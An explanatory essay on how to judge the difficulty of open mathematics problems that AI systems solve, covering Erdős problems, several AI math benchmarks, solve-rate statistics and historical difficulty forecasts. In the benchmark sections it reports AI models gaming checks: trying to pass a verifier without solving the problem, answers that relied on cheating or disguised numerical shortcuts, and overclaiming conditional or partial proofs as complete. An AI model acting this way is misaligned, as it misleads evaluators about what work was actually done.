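Many people had tried and failed to solve other Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom name three of these that AI had solved by August 2026: the unit distance conjecture, problem 146 and problem 183. All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them.

In Problem 183, every pair of points in a set is connected by a line, and each line has one of $k$ colors. With enough points, there must be a triangle whose three sides have the same color. The problem is to determine how fast the number of points needed grows with $k$. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that its model found in the summer of 2026 that this number grows faster than exponentially.

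The oldest problem on the list probably belongs here too. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest member $N$ can be in a set of $n$ positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Powers of two give $N=2^{n-1}$, or $0.5\cdot 2^n$. Erdős conjectured that $N$ is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$.

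Erdős and Leo Moser proved that $N$ must be at least a constant times $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, which is not quite enough to prove the conjecture. In the other direction, Tom Bohman constructed sets with $N$ about $0.22\cdot 2^n$. In 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any $\varepsilon>0$ there are sets with $N\le\varepsilon\, 2^n$.

Bloom has done more than any other critic to support the sceptical argument. He used to criticize the Erdős problems as a benchmark because they differ hugely in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them, and he hasn't withdrawn that criticism of the list as a whole. But he and Adamczewski call the solutions to the three famous problems a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research, so he doesn't apply the argument to every solution.

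### Tao's advice against comparing counts

Tao's GitHub wiki page listing AI contributions to the Erdős problems begins with caveats. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports two of them: the problems' difficulty spans "several orders of magnitude", and mathematicians have never looked closely at a good number of the easy ones. Tao also advises readers not to compare raw counts of solved problems. A system that has solved two problems may have done much more than one that has solved ten.

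The number of solved problems also depends on how one counts. For Aletheia's run, one could defend reporting 63, 13 or 5. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom checked the nine and found that they were Lean statements belonging to seven problems. Four of the seven were unambiguously resolved, and Bloom's site now marks a fifth, problem 741, as solved. The other two are still open because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

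This kind of vagueness is fairly easy to fix by writing down in advance what will count as a solution. Unequal difficulty is a bigger obstacle. Even with perfect records, a total that counts problem 397 and the unit distance conjecture as one each means very little. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) adds that laboratories often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much people helped, so readers can't judge a problem's difficulty from the effort spent on it either.

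### Failed attempts as a lower bound

Serious failed attempts show that a problem has at least a certain difficulty for people with the methods available to those who tried. A hiker who turns back after four hours doesn't know how far away the summit is, but does know that it is more than four hours' walk. Sceptics are therefore too quick to conclude that nothing is known about a problem's difficulty because its exact difficulty is unknown.

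A rough calculation shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose that every serious attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and that the attempts are independent. Then the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$. If we rule out any $p$ for which this is below 5%, the largest value left is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

If all independent attempts on a problem have failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds is about 6% after 50 attempts, 26% after ten and 78% after two. Two failures are therefore compatible with a problem that most competent teams would solve. Epoch AI's lowest category of open problems requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. This excludes questions like Erdős problem 124, which nobody seems to have tried, but alone it is a weak guarantee of difficulty.

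Real attempts are not independent, which weakens the bound. Mathematicians read the same papers and tend to believe the same conjectures. Most of the effort on the unit distance conjecture probably went into proving it, so fifty failed attempts may be no better than a few independent ones as evidence that a counterexample was hard to find. Joseph Myers, in the thread on problem 124, mentions that a problem may also stay open because nobody who worked on it knew the key result from elsewhere. In that case, the attempts show that the problem was hard for those people, though someone in another field might have found it routine.

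The record for Erdős's 1931 problem is better in this respect. Bohman's construction lowered the constant from 0.5 to 0.22, so people had already looked for smaller sets, which is where the counterexample lay, and had made progress without finding it. Partial results like these are probably the best evidence of difficulty, because they show that capable people worked on the problem, which direction they took, and where they got stuck.

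These papers are also evidence against the third premise, because people wrote them before any solution existed, so hindsight can't have influenced them. Even if the AI's proof turns out to be simple, mathematicians overlooked it for decades while trying to solve the problem. Without some rule like this, the sceptical position risks becoming impossible to refute, because critics could reclassify any problem as easy once an AI had solved it. Feng and colleagues come close to doing this when they write that the right expert could easily have solved any of the questions that Aletheia answered. An old exam paper supports that claim for problem 397, but for the others it is a plausible guess about what an expert would have done.

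Until recently, very few AI solutions could be defended by the lower bound on a problem's difficulty. In August 2026 Bloom picked out the 68 Erdős problems he considered most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom give his estimate that AI had by then solved only three to five problems of that caliber, a few percent of the hundred or more it had helped to settle. For most of the rest, the published record is too thin to support any bound, and the sceptics are right about them. But 17 of Bloom's 68 had been solved by October 29, many of them by OpenAI's models. Most of the 68 had received a great deal of attention over several decades, so it is getting harder to dismiss AI's successes as solutions to neglected problems.

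The record of failed human attempts may also stop growing. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta that he no longer tries: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." If others do the same, new problems will have few failed human attempts on record, and mathematicians will need another way to show that they are hard.

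## The view that only solve rates on fixed lists of problems can be trusted

A fixed list lets researchers compare two AI systems without knowing how hard any one problem is. Both systems face the same mix of hard and easy problems, so if they have the same budget and every outcome is reported, the one that solves more is probably more capable. School exams work the same way. Examiners often misjudge how hard individual questions are, but the marks still rank the candidates reasonably well.

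People who take this view object mostly to how results are announced, and much less to the use of open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom share Tao's complaints about unreported failures, undisclosed costs and human help, and call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator." They add that hardly anyone runs different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which model is better or when models first became able to find such proofs. A fixed list, a published budget and a ban on human help address all these complaints.

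### How unreported failures weaken the evidence

Suppose that 80% of the problems on a list are hard and 20% are easy ones that people overlooked, and that nobody knows which are which. A weak system solves 10% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones. A strong system solves 60% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones. (All these numbers are invented.) On a problem drawn at random from the list, their chances of success are

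$$\text{weak: } 0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0=0.02,\qquad \text{strong: } 0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1=0.20.$$

Now someone names one such problem in advance, and a system of unknown strength solves it. A strong system was ten times as likely as a weak one to do this, so an observer who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 91% confident that the system is strong. The solution is good evidence of the system's strength, even though the sceptics are right that it doesn't show the problem was hard. Even if the system is strong, there is a 60% chance that the problem was one of the easy ones.

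Suppose instead that a company tries 100 problems and says only that it solved one. The strong system is almost certain to solve at least one, and the weak system has a chance of $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of doing so. The ratio falls from 10 to about 1.15, so the same observer should raise their probability that the system is the strong one from 50% to only about 54%.

Reporting all 100 outcomes would make the evidence very strong. If each attempt is independent, 20 successes favor "strong" by more than a trillion to one, while five successes favor "weak" by more than 2,000 to one. A press release about five solved open problems would look impressive, and in this example it would describe a weak system. (Real odds would be less extreme, because attempts are not independent and systems come in more than two strengths.)

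Companies sometimes report how many problems they tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems. But to compare OpenAI's model with another one, someone would have to run the other model on the same problems.

### Lists that require a proof in Lean

The published lists differ most in how they establish that a problem has been solved. FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open both require a proof in Lean.

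For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website. He required that each solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it, and he set no upper limit on difficulty. He also tried to keep the problems independent, so that solving one would not immediately settle another. But seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so a single insight could conceivably answer several.

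Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must prove either the conjecture or its negation. A program called Comparator then checks that the theorem is exactly the one on the list and that the proof assumes only Lean's standard axioms.

Of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two. One concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of $n$ positive whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that there are at least a constant times $\log n$ such primes, and Erdős later asked for a bound that grows faster. Astra proved a lower bound of a constant times $\sqrt n$, at a cost of $247. Its other solution disproved a conjecture about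 coloring infinite networks and cost $218. All the remaining attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof.

The budget was less uniform than planned. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated its spending at an older model's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, so Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed one solution, the disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, because it had cost $405. With the larger accidental budget, Astra would have scored 4% instead of 3%.

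Astra also had many extra attempts, some with larger budgets. Over all its attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. On 56 of the other problems, 172 completed attempts produced no solutions. Astra's score leaves out the extra solutions, which is right on this view because the other models had no extra attempts.

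OEIS Open has 492 much more obscure problems. A Google DeepMind team started with 2,649 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and suited to automated proof. Eight were excluded for technical reasons. Adamczewski found that one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the conjectures, and that 47% of the conjectures are about sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references.

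One of Sun's conjectures, from 2013, is typical. It concerns the remainders when $2^k-k$ is divided by $n$, for $k=1,2,3$ and so on. Sun conjectured that it always takes fewer than $2(p_n-1)$ terms for every possible remainder to appear, where $p_n$ is the $n$-th prime. Claude Fable 5 disproved this for \$56 with the counterexample $n=550{,}172$.

Adamczewski ran three models on the full list at $50 per problem, and ran later models on Lite, a random subset of 100 problems, at $200 per problem.

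| Model | OEIS Open | FrontierMath Erdős ($300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | not tested | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% (Lite, $200) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% (Lite, $200) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% (full, $50) | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% (full, $50) | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% (full, $50) | not tested |

On the full list, each solved problem cost between $6 and $10 on average. Some of the Lean statements probably misstate the original conjectures, and such mistakes tend to make a problem easier. Adamczewski thinks they are unlikely to help one model much more than another, so they affect the models' scores more than their ranking.

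Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of 100 open problems on one list but none of 68 on the other, where it had a larger budget. The claim that "AI solves 44% of open problems" therefore means nothing unless we know which problems were tested. The budget for each attempt also matters, since the solve rate on OEIS Open rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Solve rates can rank models on the same list at the same budget, but a rate from one list doesn't apply to another.

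### Lists that a program can check

HorizonMath avoids Lean by asking for answers that an ordinary program can test. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, had AI agents search the research literature for suitable problems, and experts then narrowed down the list. Of the 113 problems, ten have known answers and serve for calibration. The rest come in three kinds:

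- Some ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. The formula must normally agree with the decimal to 20 digits.
- Some ask for an object that beats the best published one.
- Some ask for an object that nobody has found, such as three 10 by 10 Latin squares, each orthogonal to the other two. A Latin square of this size contains each of ten symbols once in every row and column. Two are orthogonal if laying one over the other gives each of the 100 ordered pairs of symbols once.

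Matching 20 digits is strong evidence for a formula but not proof. If no such trio of Latin squares exists, no answer can pass, however good the model is. In Lean, a model could score by proving that none exists.

Another AI model screens the answers for forbidden shortcuts, such as numerical integration presented as an exact formula. The last column of this table shows how many answers had the right numerical value but failed that screening.

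| Model | Calibration problems solved (of 10) | Open problems solved (of 103) | Rejected for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | not given |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

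The best overall score was 13 of 113, or 11.5%, but more than half of those 13 problems had known answers. The best rate on the open problems alone was about 6%. Without the screening, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would have scored 60 instead of 10. Wang and colleagues admit that the screening model may sometimes accept a subtle loophole or reject a legitimate answer.

Usage is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.6 Sol Max wrote about 37,000 tokens per problem, or 322,000 per problem solved. Most models ran at their highest effort setting rather than on an equal budget, so the comparison is less controlled than on the Lean lists.

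qtBench, a smaller list of 29 open problems in algebraic combinatorics, has the same weakness to a greater degree. Many of the problems require a simple rule that explains why certain polynomials have the coefficients they do. A program can check that a rule reproduces the known coefficients, but it is easy to invent an arbitrary rule that fits them and explains nothing. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows the program with an AI judge and then expert review. GPT-6 Astra had two hours per problem, and none of its answers passed both the program and the judge. It often abandoned a problem and tried to pass the checker without solving it.

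OpenAI's internal models did much better on the same list. The company returned proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of them genuine and say that at least four relied on some form of cheating. These runs are not reproducible, so ten out of 29 is not a fair comparison with Astra's zero. Still, the results show that a carefully controlled score for a public model can be far below what a laboratory's internal models can already do.

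### A list marked by AI judges

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 82 problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. Solutions are arguments in ordinary language. The team found candidate problems with the Large Knowledge Model, a tool built from scientific papers, then checked the later literature for solutions. They favored problems where a reader could check the decisive steps fairly easily.

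Each model had up to 12 hours per problem, with no web access and no fixed token budget. Four AI models then independently marked every submission. This table shows how many problems each judge considered solved.

| Model | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7.0% |
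| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4% |

Astra ranks first under every judge, and eight of its solutions convinced all four. The ranking of the other models depends on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 22 submissions from the two OpenAI models and 8 from the other five models combined, while the other three judges accepted, on average, about 16 and 24 respectively. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol favors its own family or catches errors in the other models' work that the other judges miss.

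Most failures were partial results. Models often treated a conditional argument as unconditional, or checked finitely many cases and claimed to have proved them all. Li and colleagues say that experts still need to review the solutions, since four judges can make the same mistake. OpenProblemBench's solve rates are therefore less trustworthy than those of the Lean lists and HorizonMath, although OpenProblemBench covers kinds of argument that those lists exclude.

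### The error on a short list

A short list gives an imprecise score even if every mark is correct. If a model would solve a share $p$ of a large pool of similar problems, its score on $n$ of them, drawn at random, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p=10\%$ and $n=68$, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so two models with the same true solve rate of 10% could easily score 6% and 14%. Halving the error would take 272 problems. On the full OEIS Open list, the error is smaller, about 2 points, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is still only 4 points.

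The formula fails for a model that solves nothing, because it gives an error of zero. The bound used earlier for failed human attempts works better. If a model fails on 68 independent problems, the 95% upper bound on its solve rate is $1-0.05^{1/68}$, or about 4.3%. That is higher than Astra's 2.9% (2 out of 68). The benchmark run alone therefore provides only weak evidence that Astra is better than any particular other model.

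The extra attempts help a little. Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so these were not lucky runs. It solved the 1931 problem in only two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. A single attempt per problem misses some problems that a model can solve. Repeating attempts reduces that error, but it doesn't remove the luck in which problems are on the list.

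### When solved problems leave the list

Because later models may learn a published solution in training, a solved problem has to come off the list. The problems that remain are harder on average. Take the invented list again, with 20 easy and 80 hard problems. The strong system solves 12 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones, which leaves 8 easy and 72 hard. A second system that is exactly as strong would be expected to solve

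$$0.6\times 8+0.1\times 72=12$$

of these 80 problems. It scores 15% where the first system scored 20%, so a chart of the two scores would show a decline in ability that never happened. The drop would be bigger if the two systems tended to solve the same problems, as they probably would.

This is already a practical concern for FrontierMath Erdős, where 17 of the 68 problems were solved in about two months. Epoch AI says that, as of October 29, 2026, no tested model had a published training cutoff late enough to include the solutions. For later models, it proposes dropping the problems solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

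Scoring models only on the 51 problems that remain unsolved keeps the list the same for everyone, but it is unfair to the older models. Both of Astra's benchmark successes are among the 17 solved problems, so its original score on the other 51 is necessarily zero, and any new model that solves even one will look better. Running Astra again on those 51 would only partly fix this, because they include none of the problems it has already solved. It would be fairer to test Astra and the new model on a new list.

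Epoch AI points out that if a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, the failure presumably still counts against the later model, even if the solution was in its training data.

First Proof (2026) uses new problems in each batch. Its third batch, in October 2026, had ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Five systems had 24 hours each, and thirty experts graded the anonymized answers. GPT-6 Astra got 7 right for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic system that runs on top of Astra, got 9 right for $1,888. In the previous batch, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model had each solved two fewer. The increase might reflect better systems or easier problems, or it might be chance, since each batch has only ten problems.

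Another design keeps the same problems but requires each new result to beat the best one so far. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) uses functions whose values mathematicians know only for small $n$. (The largest number of points on an $n$ by $n$ grid with no isosceles triangle would be one such function.) For each of ten functions, the benchmark records the best upper and lower bounds that anyone has submitted with a Lean proof, and a system scores by improving one of these 20 records. Agents based on two newer models improved 19 of them. But for eight of the ten functions, at least one record still grows at a worse rate than the best published bound. Some of this progress may therefore be catching up with published results, so contamination is a problem here too.

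### The extra work of writing proofs in Lean

A model can find a correct argument and still score zero because it can't write the argument in Lean. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't let a model assume a deep theorem that is missing from Lean's library. A model that found something like the unit distance proof, which takes 1.2 million lines of Lean, would probably use up its budget before it finished formalizing the proof.

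*AutoformBench* (2026) tests formalization separately. In each of its 341 tasks, drawn from 24 advanced sources, the model receives an ordinary-language proof of a known result and only has to translate it into Lean. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether the model could build the missing definitions and intermediate results.

Supporters of Lean-based lists reply that every model faces the same requirement and that any problem counted as solved has a correct solution. So the score is a lower bound on a model's mathematical ability, possibly a very low one. It is less reliable for comparing models' mathematical ability, because one model could score higher by being better at Lean. The requirement also favors some problems over others. Both of Astra's benchmark solutions use elementary methods, which need little background from Lean's library. That might be because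 elementary proofs are easier to write in Lean, or because they are easier to find.

Dropping the requirement also has drawbacks. OpenProblemBench's judges disagreed about which submissions were correct, and First Proof's experts have to grade again for every new system.

### Whether the lists resemble the rest of mathematics

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they could never appear on a list like HorizonMath. A list that uses Lean can include many more of them, but only those that people can state with definitions from Lean's library or short additions to them.

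OpenProblemBench shows how strongly this kind of selection can affect a score. With Qwen3.8-Max as the judge, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems and one of the 46 mathematics problems, and no other model solved any of the mathematics problems. Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how they chose the problems. They looked for answers that are easy to check, which gave them broad, old conjectures in mathematics, including one by Goldbach from 1742, but often gave them extensions of a known construction in physics.

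An atypical list can still rank models if the models that do well on it also tend to do well elsewhere. Epoch AI expects progress on Erdős problems to be "at least somewhat correlated" with progress in mathematics generally, which is probably true. But every problem on these lists is a question that somebody else has already found and stated precisely. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Daniel Litt, who says that in his own research, discovering the right intermediate statement is often much harder than proving it. A model may have to find some of these statements during a long proof, but solve rates don't measure whether it can ask good new questions.

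## Can mathematicians tell how hard a problem is before it is solved?

Fixed lists avoid the need to judge how hard any one problem is, but mathematicians make such judgments whenever they choose a thesis topic or offer a prize. A few of these judgments are on record, so we can check them against what happened.

### Hilbert's ranking

The best-known misjudgment of a problem's difficulty is David Hilbert's. In a number theory lecture at Göttingen around 1919, he named three problems that look simple but are extremely hard, and guessed how long each would remain unsolved.

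- The Riemann hypothesis had seen much recent progress, and Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof.
- Fermat's Last Theorem seemed to need entirely new methods. The youngest people in the audience might live to see it proved.
- The third problem was to prove that $2^{\sqrt2}$ is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients (other than zero itself). Nobody in the hall would live to see that.

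The problems were solved in the reverse of the order Hilbert expected. Rodion Kuzmin proved that $2^{\sqrt2}$ is transcendental in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Fermat's Last Theorem remained open until the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026.

The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who arrived in Göttingen as a student in 1919 and became a leading number theorist. Constance Reid tells it in her biography of Hilbert, and Cosgrave quotes the passage at length in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*. Reid relays Siegel's recollection, and the passage dates the lecture to 1919 in one place and 1920 in another. Later writers add little, and Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2026), in *A formalization of the Gelfond-Schneider theorem*, repeat the ranking without citing a source. But Reid says that Siegel reminded Hilbert of the remark in a letter about ten years after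 the lecture. If so, Hilbert was the person best placed to contradict him, so the gist is probably right, though I wouldn't put much weight on the exact words.

Hilbert had thought about this problem for a long time. It was part of the seventh of the 23 problems he presented in Paris in 1900, when he wrote that solving it would require "entirely new methods". The breakthrough came in 1929, when Alexander Gelfond proved that a related number, $e^\pi$, is transcendental. Cosgrave's sketch of the argument goes roughly like this:

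1. Suppose that $e^\pi$ is algebraic, meaning that it is a root of some such polynomial. Then the function $e^{\pi z}$ has an algebraic value at every Gaussian integer $a+bi$, because $e^{\pi(a+bi)}=(e^\pi)^a(-1)^b$.
2. Write the function as an infinite series built around those points. The size of the $n$-th coefficient is at most about $e^{-n\log n}$.
3. Each coefficient is also an algebraic number of limited complexity. Unless it is zero, it can't be smaller than about $e^{-\frac12 n\log n}$.
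4. For large $n$ these two bounds contradict each other, so all the later coefficients are zero. That would make $e^{\pi z}$ a polynomial, which it isn't.

George Pólya used the same kind of series in work published in 1916, three years before the lecture, to study functions that take whole-number values at 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hilbert could see that the existing attacks on $2^{\sqrt2}$ were inadequate, but he had no way to tell how close a closely related method, developed for a different question, was to solving the problem.

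This anecdote covers only three problems, and people retell it because Hilbert was so wrong. A random guess would put three problems in exactly the wrong order one time in six. Hilbert's other judgments are mixed. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* notes that somebody had solved the third of his 23 problems before he posed it, but had not published the solution, and that Max Dehn then solved it very quickly. *Tweaking the Beukers Integrals In Search of More Miraculous Irrationality Proofs* (Dougherty-Bliss, Koutschan and Zeilberger, 2021) says that Hilbert mentioned two other problems just before the list, and that he probably thought them harder than any of the 23. These problems, both still open 121 years later, were to prove that there are infinitely many primes of the form $2^n+1$ and that the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, is irrational.

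### How long conjectures last

AI Impacts, a research group, compiled a larger sample as a rough guide to how long theoretical problems in AI might take. In 2014 it collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and settled, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses this list to estimate what share of conjectures is still open a given number of years after being posed.

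The difficulty is what to do with conjectures that are still open. Leaving them out would make conjectures look short-lived, and nobody knows when they will be solved. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, counts each one as open up to its present age and then drops it from the sample. Suppose there are five conjectures. Three were solved, after 10, 40 and 80 years, and two are still open at ages 20 and 60. At 10 years, one of five is solved, so the estimated share still open is 4/5. At 40 years only three are left in the sample, because one has dropped out at age 20. One of the three is solved, which gives

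$$\frac45\times\frac23=\frac{8}{15}\approx 53\%.$$

At 80 years only one conjecture is left, and its solution brings the curve down to zero. The far end of such a curve therefore depends on very few cases. Bergal's curve reaches zero at 750 years. The spreadsheet function used for the fit could not handle that point, and Bergal left it out.

The rest of the curve closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, a quarter after 234, and so on. From the half-life we can work out the hazard rate, the chance that a still unsolved problem is solved in the next year, and the corresponding chance for a decade:

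$$1-2^{-1/117}\approx 0.6\%,\qquad 1-2^{-10/117}\approx 6\%.$$

With 500 famous problems like these, we would expect about three to be solved each year even if nobody's abilities were improving.

An exponential curve has an odd consequence. Let $T$ be the time a conjecture stays open. If it has already been open for $s$ years, the chance that it stays open for another $t$ years is

$$P(T>s+t\mid T>s)=\frac{2^{-(s+t)/117}}{2^{-s/117}}=2^{-t/117}.$$

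The age $s$ cancels out, so in this model a long wait does not suggest that a solution is near. A conjecture from 1742 has the same 6% chance of being solved in the next decade as one from last year.

Conjectures may differ in difficulty. If they do, the average yearly chance of solving those still open should fall with age, because the easy ones tend to be solved first. Suppose half the problems on a list have a 10% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average is about 5% at the start. After 30 years nearly all the easy problems have been solved, so the remaining problems are harder on average, with about a 0.5% chance of being solved each year.

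So it is slightly strange that Bergal's curve fits a constant rate. Perhaps the number of mathematicians has grown and their tools have improved, which raises the chance of solving a problem as it ages and cancels out the effect. Or perhaps the easy conjectures are missing from the data, since people rarely write encyclopedia articles about conjectures that were settled in six months.

Bergal raises a version of this second worry, that conjectures which were hard to solve may be more notable. This would make the half-life too long for ordinary problems. People may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which would make the half-life too short. Very recent solutions may be over-represented too, and Bergal warns that the far end of the curve is based on few data points. "About a century" is therefore a reasonable summary for famous conjectures, but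 the estimate of 117 years is not precise to the decade.

AI has changed the rate at which problems are solved. At the historical rate of 0.6% a year, about 0.07 of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems should have been solved in two months. Instead, 17 were, roughly 250 times as many. Bloom's problems are not a sample of Wikipedia's, but it's hard to see how that could explain so large a difference. Anyone who used the historical rate in August 2026 to judge how likely these problems were to stay unsolved would have been badly wrong, even if the rate was accurate for the past.

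### What logic rules out

A theorem of logic shows that, in any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, no computable function can take the length of a provable statement and return an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof.

Suppose there were a computable function $f$ such that every provable statement of $n$ symbols has a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols. Then a computer could decide whether any given statement is provable. It would calculate $f(n)$, generate every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether one of them is a proof. If none is, the statement has no proof. But it follows from the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 that no program can decide whether a statement is provable in every case, so no such function exists.

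For any computable function $f(n)$, such as $n^{10}$ or a tower of $n$ twos, there is a provable statement of some length $n$ whose shortest proof is longer than $f(n)$. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that the conjectures mathematicians work on are among such statements. Nor does it show that difficulty is unknowable in principle, as people sometimes conclude. An estimate that was right nine times out of ten would be very useful, and the theorem doesn't rule one out. The theorem is also only about length, and even a three-page proof can take decades to find.

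Gregory Chaitin, who has proved theorems about the limits of formal systems, encountered this gap between general results and particular problems. In *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, he recalls that Fermat's Last Theorem was a favorite suggestion when people asked for a specific result that might lie beyond the usual axioms. Then in June 1993, while chairing a session at a meeting, he had to announce that Wiles had just proved it. Chaitin had never claimed that the general theory showed the problem to be unsolvable, and he admits, "I can't analyze Fermat's last theorem with these methods."

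Some problems have a computable upper limit on the effort needed to solve them, but it is too high to show whether they would take a weekend or a millennium. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. For years, 668 by 668 was the smallest size for which nobody knew whether one existed. A computer could settle the question by trying every table of that size, but there are $2^{446{,}224}$ of them.

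### Erdős's prizes

Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his problems, usually offering more for the ones he thought were harder. The amounts are therefore rough estimates of difficulty by someone who knew the problems as well as anyone.

| Problem | Prize | Starting point | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced numbers in dense sets | $1,000 | 1936 | 1975, by Endre Szemerédi |
| Unusually large gaps between primes | $10,000 | Robert Rankin's bound of 1938 | 2014, by two groups |
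| Discrepancy of sequences of +1 and −1 | $500 | about 1932 | 2015, by Terence Tao |
| Unit distances | $500 | 1946 | 2026, by an OpenAI model |
| Sets with distinct subset sums | $500 | 1931 | 2026, by an OpenAI model |

Prize size was a poor predictor of how long these problems would stay open. The \$1,000 problem stayed open for 39 years, and each of the \$500 problems stayed open at least twice as long. The \$10,000 problem took 76 years, less than any of the \$500 problems.

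The table can't settle much because it covers only five famous problems, all of them solved. It can't include a large prize that nobody ever claims, which would be evidence that Erdős judged difficulty well. The sums also reflect other factors, such as how much Erdős wanted an answer, what he could afford, and what a dollar was worth when he made the offer. The prize for the unit distance problem rose from \$300 to \$500 while the problem remained unsolved. That increase looks more like a response to failed attempts than a forecast, and the new prize was still half of what Szemerédi had earned for a problem that took half as long to solve.

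The unit distance prize was for a proof or a disproof, so the amount doesn't show which was harder. Most people, including Erdős, misjudged this because they were estimating how hard it would be to prove the conjecture, which can't be done.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved questions, is the most systematic attempt to record mathematicians' difficulty ratings before problems are solved. Prizes and lecture remarks also indicate expected difficulty, but they are scattered and were not designed to be tested. The collection started in January 2026 with a pilot set of 14 problems and grew to 50 on July 31. Mathematicians propose problems, mostly from their own research, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Romik reviews them.

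Every problem needs a verifier, so most ask for a specific object or an algorithm. Some require an algorithm that works for every whole number, and no program can test them all. For these problems, the verifier runs the proposed algorithm on numbers that are too large for brute force and have no known answer. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but not a proof.

Each problem belongs to one of four tiers. Epoch AI defines them by who would care about a solution:

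| Tier | Definition | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, tried by at least two independent teams, linked to broader questions, but no priority for a large research program | A graph that pushes a certain Ramsey number above $4n-2$ |
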